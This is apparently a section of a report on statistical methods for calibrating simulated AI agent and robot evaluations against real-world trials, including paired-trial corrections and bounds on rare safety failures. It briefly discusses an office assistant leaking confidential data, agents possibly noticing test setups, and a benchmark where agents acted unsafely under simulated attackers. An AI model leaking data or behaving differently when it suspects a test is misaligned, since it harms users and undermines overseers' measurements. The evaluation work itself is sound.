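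In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies in simulation under three degrees of change to the lighting and the camera's viewpoint, and found that the effect of lighting depended heavily on the policy. On a task that involved operating a switch-like part, two policies succeeded 85% and 79% of the time under normal conditions. Under the most severe lighting, one still succeeded 83% of the time and the other only 11%. A policy called DP3 coped best with changes in lighting, while the π0 family of models coped best with changes in viewpoint. A series of tests that added only one of these changes would have given a misleading ranking for the other.

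An evaluator can also create a false interaction by designing the harder levels around one model. *GRADUS* (2026) describes software that builds difficult tasks by searching for ones that Claude Opus 4.5 solves only some of the time. Opus 4.5's success fell from between 85% and 89% on the original tasks to between 43% and 60% on the new ones, but part of that decline comes from the way the tasks were selected. The success of three other models, which were not used to build the tasks, fell by 18% to 44%. Their results are better evidence that the new tasks are harder, but comparing these models with Opus 4.5 on those tasks would be unfair to Opus 4.5.

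### Correcting simulations with paired trials

Even level 6 is a simulation. To find out how it differs from a live account, the evaluator needs paired trials, in which the same agent handles the same case in both. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a small number of real measurements with a large number of easily obtained predictions. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues apply a version they call SureSim to robots, using simulated results as the predictions.

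Suppose there are n paired cases and N additional cases that exist only in simulation. If f(x) is the simulated score on case x and y is the real score, the estimate of the average real score is

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [yᵢ − f(xᵢ)].

The first term is the average of the additional simulations. The second, which Badithela and colleagues call the rectifier, is the average difference between reality and simulation on the paired cases. (SureSim's main version also includes the paired simulations in the first average, which changes little when N is much larger than n.)

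Suppose the office assistant succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated cases. On 50 paired cases, it succeeds 78% of the time in simulation and 60% of the time in live accounts. The estimated live success rate is 0.80 + (0.60 − 0.78) = 0.62. This is slightly higher than the 0.60 from the live cases alone because the paired cases were slightly harder than average in simulation.

The correction removes the simulator's average error, however large it is. The precision of the estimate depends on whether the simulator predicts which cases will fail. This is a different correlation from the one that robotics researchers calculate across policies, because it compares individual cases for a single agent. If ρ is this paired correlation, and σ_y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, then

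standard error = √[σ_f²/N + (σ_y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_yσ_f)/n].

The 50 live cases alone give a standard error of about 0.069. With a paired correlation of 0.6, adding the simulations lowers it to about 0.059, which is as precise as 68 live cases would be. Running even more simulations hardly helps, because the 50 pairs alone contribute a standard error of about 0.058. If the correlation is below about 0.44, adding the simulations raises the standard error, and the evaluator would do better to use only the live cases.

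### SureSim with 60 paired trials

Badithela and colleagues tested two robot-arm policies on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They had trained one policy on a single task, putting a tomato on a plate. The other was π0, a general-purpose model that they had trained further on seven objects. Software turned a photograph of each object into a 3D model for the simulator. Each analysis used 60 paired cases and several hundred to about 2,100 additional simulated cases.

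| Policy | Paired correlation | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.246 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.825 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.983 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the first two rows, real trials alone would have needed considerably more robot time to give intervals as narrow as SureSim's. In the last row, π0 almost always succeeded, so the real scores had very little variation for the simulator to predict.

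The method requires that the paired cases be chosen at random from the same population as the additional simulations, and that this population match the target environment. Badithela and colleagues couldn't fully meet these conditions because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. They took the additional objects from another collection and removed those unlike anything in the real set. With four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.820 in simulation on the copies of the real objects but 0.772 on the additional ones. The formula therefore gives about 0.78, although the robot averaged 0.825 on the real objects. The right number depends on which collection better represents the objects the robot will encounter.

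An office assistant would have the same problem if most of the sandbox cases were refunds and most of the live ones were appointments. Pairing is still feasible, even though only one agent can handle Ortiz's refund in the live account, because both runs in a pair use the same agent. The developer can copy the account just before the live run and have the same assistant handle the copy afterward. A single run may also succeed or fail by luck, which lowers the correlation. Badithela and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging 20 simulated runs, with slightly different object positions, for each real starting position. A developer could likewise average 20 runs of each copied case.

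Very small experiments can make the correction look better than it is. Xu and colleagues applied it to three sets of 20 paired trials for a robot policy called π0.5. The real trials alone gave estimates from 55% to 75%. After correction, the standard deviation across the three sets fell from 11.5 points to 2.6, and one estimate rose from 55% to 66%, close to the 65% from a much larger set of real trials. However, according to the published counts, simulation and reality agreed in only 41 of the 60 pairs, a correlation of about 0.32. At that correlation, the formula gives a standard error of about 12 points for 20 pairs, slightly larger than for the real trials alone, so the three corrected estimates were probably close together partly by luck.

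### Giving the simulations less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve the problem of unhelpful simulations by giving them a weight, λ:

estimate = (average of real scores) + λ × (average of additional simulations − average of paired simulations).

With λ = 1, this is the formula above. With λ = 0, it ignores the simulations. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) points out that every weight between 0 and 1 leaves the expected value of the estimate the same, so evaluators can choose whichever gives the smallest standard error. For an average, that weight is

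λ = ρσ_y / [σ_f(1 + n/N)].

In the office example, the weight is about 0.68. Using it changes the estimate to 0.61 and reduces the standard error from 0.059 to 0.056. The weight matters more when the simulator is poor. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.069 from live cases alone and rises to 0.082 when simulations are added without the weight. With the weight it is 0.068, so the simulations add almost no precision but no longer make the estimate worse.

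The evaluator has to estimate the best weight from the pairs, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove their guarantees for large samples, so the interval may be too narrow with 20 or 50 pairs. Badithela and colleagues use intervals that are valid for any number of trials. They also tested a related method without that guarantee, and its intervals became less likely to contain the true value as they added simulations.

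Other methods address practical difficulties in collecting real data. An evaluator who checks an ordinary interval after every real trial and stops when it looks good will be overconfident. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, combine simulations with intervals that remain valid whenever the evaluator stops, and demonstrate the method on synthetic examples. *X4Val* (2026) is for cases without exact pairs. It predicts real results using a few real trials and plentiful data from other platforms, then uses these predictions to narrow the interval. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares ways of choosing the most informative 100 real trials across camera angles, table heights and object positions. Trials chosen this way aren't a random sample, so an evaluator can't use them directly in the formulas above.

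### Recalibrating after launch

A developer can keep correcting predictions after releasing an agent. Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, studied two past deployments of automatic ordering systems at a large retailer. To forecast how many goods would arrive at the retailer's warehouses under a new ordering policy, before any data on that policy existed, they trained a model on simulations of the policy. They then compared its forecasts with what actually happened.

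The simulation-trained model had a lower average error than the same model trained on real data from earlier policies, by 1 to 3 percentage points in one deployment and 13 to 19 in the other. Once they had four weeks of real results, Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the forecasts to the outcomes and used it to adjust later forecasts. This lowered the error from 9.4% to 6.9% in the best case, but it did not help at every forecast horizon.

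A developer of office assistants could do the same with past releases, predicting each one's live success rate using only the information available before its release. This would test the whole calibration method, not just one prediction. It would work less well for an assistant that differs greatly from all earlier ones.

### Predicting agent scores from cheaper tests

Calibration can also start from tests much simpler than a sandbox. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts models' scores on four agent benchmarks from their answers to 100 short questions, at about a hundredth of the cost of testing the agents. It picks the questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks, favoring those whose results best match how models rank on the agent benchmark. It then fits a linear formula to predict the score from the answers.

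Song and colleagues tested the method on 14 models. For each one, they chose the questions and fitted the formula using only the other 13, then predicted that model's score.

| Agent benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (coding with images) | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
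| SWT-bench (writing software tests) | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

PACE predicts scores on SWE-bench Verified with the smallest error but ranks the models least accurately there, probably because their scores are close together. Surprisingly, it relied heavily on visual puzzles and questions about web pages to predict scores on this text-only coding test. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models already do well on simple coding questions, so those questions hardly separate them. The visual questions may work because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. If so, the prediction would fail for a new model that codes well but is poor with images.

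Predicting a left-out model is also easier than predicting a future one. The 14 models include close relatives, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so the formula was often calibrated on a model similar to the one left out. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the error may grow for a new model unlike those used for calibration, and advise updating the set of models regularly.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, ran a stricter test. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model account for most of the differences in scores. They then predicted the scores of 27 models using only scores from earlier models and a few of each new model's own scores. The typical error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures make the method look better than it is, because each known score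 counts as a prediction with zero error. For a model with 25 public scores, revealing ten automatically makes 40% of the errors zero. Still, an error of about 5 points with five known scores suggests that such predictions can work for newly released models.

The number of models used for calibration also matters. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) compares methods that predict a model's full benchmark score from its answers to a small selection of the questions. The paper's own method generally had the smallest errors when trained on results from 30 or 50 other models, but performed poorly when trained on very few.

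A new agent may still differ from all the models used to fit a formula, so an evaluator should measure at least some of its results directly. All three studies predict benchmark scores, and they provide no evidence that 100 short questions can predict success in live accounts.

### Three hundred trials without a violation

Safety needs separate treatment because the most important failures are rare and an evaluator may not be able to risk causing them. Suppose the office assistant handles 300 live requests without sending confidential data to the wrong person. Its true violation rate could still be about 1%, as it could after 300 clean sandbox runs, because an assistant with that rate would have about a 5% chance of completing 300 requests without a violation ((1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In general, after n trials with no violations, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n,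 so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a violation.

The limit is much weaker if the trials aren't independent. Suppose the 300 requests came from ten accounts, and something about an account, such as its size, determines whether the agent ever leaks data there. The evaluator has seen only ten independent cases, so the result is compatible with leaks in up to 26% of accounts.

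Prediction-powered inference helps little here. Suppose the agent commits violations in 2% of 1,000 simulated cases. In 300 pairs of simulated and live runs, it commits violations in 3% of the simulated runs and none of the live ones. The estimate is then 0.02 + (0 − 0.03) = −0.01, an impossible rate. Without live violations, we also can't measure how well the simulator predicts them. SureSim had a similar problem with π0's easier positions, where real failures were too rare for simulation to help.

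Some dangerous cases can't be paired with a live test, because no company would let an agent leak real payment records. The developer could instead plant invented customer records in a live account, or install a guard that blocks the message before it is sent. Either method would measure how often the agent attempts the leak, but not whether the attempt would have succeeded, and the agent might notice the setup. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a robotics study that used generated video to look for safety violations and compared the simulator with over 1,600 real trials. Developers can investigate any violation that appears in such a simulator, but finding none is reassuring only if the simulator has correctly predicted similar violations before.

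A correction learned from mild failures may not work for severe ones. Suppose the assistant messages the wrong colleague in 4% of sandbox runs and 8% of live ones, and leaks payment records in 0.1% of sandbox runs. If the live account adds 4 percentage points to every failure rate, the live rate of leaks is 4.1%. If it doubles every rate, the live rate is 0.2%, about a twentieth as high. The mild failures fit both rules equally well. Both predictions may also be wrong, because a severe failure can have a different cause. For example, live accounts may have extra safeguards around payment records, or the assistant may be more careful with them.

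For severe failures, an evaluator can therefore report the sandbox rate, the number of live trials, and the limit those trials set, but shouldn't combine them into a single corrected rate.

### What to claim and what to report

Sandbox results alone support only a claim about the agent's success rate in that sandbox. A successful prediction of level 6 supports claims about the simulated levels through level 6. Paired trials support a claim about the live accounts. In the office example, the evaluator could say that this version of the assistant completes about 62% of requests in the refund team's accounts, with a 95% interval of 50% to 74%. The claim doesn't cover other teams, later versions or complications that never occurred in the pairs.

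Readers can judge such a claim only if they know how the test worked. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents in 1,072 scenarios with simulated tools and judged 47.1% of runs unsafe on average. They describe each scenario by the agent's task, the state of the environment, the tools, a simulated attacker and the criteria for judging the run. For most kinds of risk, agents behaved unsafely less often when the prompt warned them about safety than when it said they were trusted to work independently. Runs were limited to four turns, or ten in a separate check on 180 scenarios. The same agents could have received a very different score with another prompt, attacker or turn limit.

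A report on the office assistant could state the following for both the test and the target environment:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | Model version, scaffold, memory settings |
| Tasks | Refunds, replies and appointments, with the share of each |
| Data | 500 invented messages in the test; 50,000 real ones in the target |
| Tools | Number, permissions, how often they fail, whether failures are visible |
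| Other actors | Simulated or real customers; colleagues who can change records |
| Instructions | Exact wording on authority, safety and when to ask for approval |
| Limits | Maximum turns, time, cost and input length |
| Human help | When people may step in, and how often they did |
| Scoring | Who or what judged the result, and by which criteria |
| Signs of a test | How often the agent appeared to suspect one |
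| Paired trials | Number, method of selection, paired correlation |
| Predictions | Each forecast made in advance, and the result |

If the developer later replaces the model or changes the scaffold, the agent's simulated and live scores may change by different amounts. The old correction may then be wrong, and the developer can check it only by running new paired trials.
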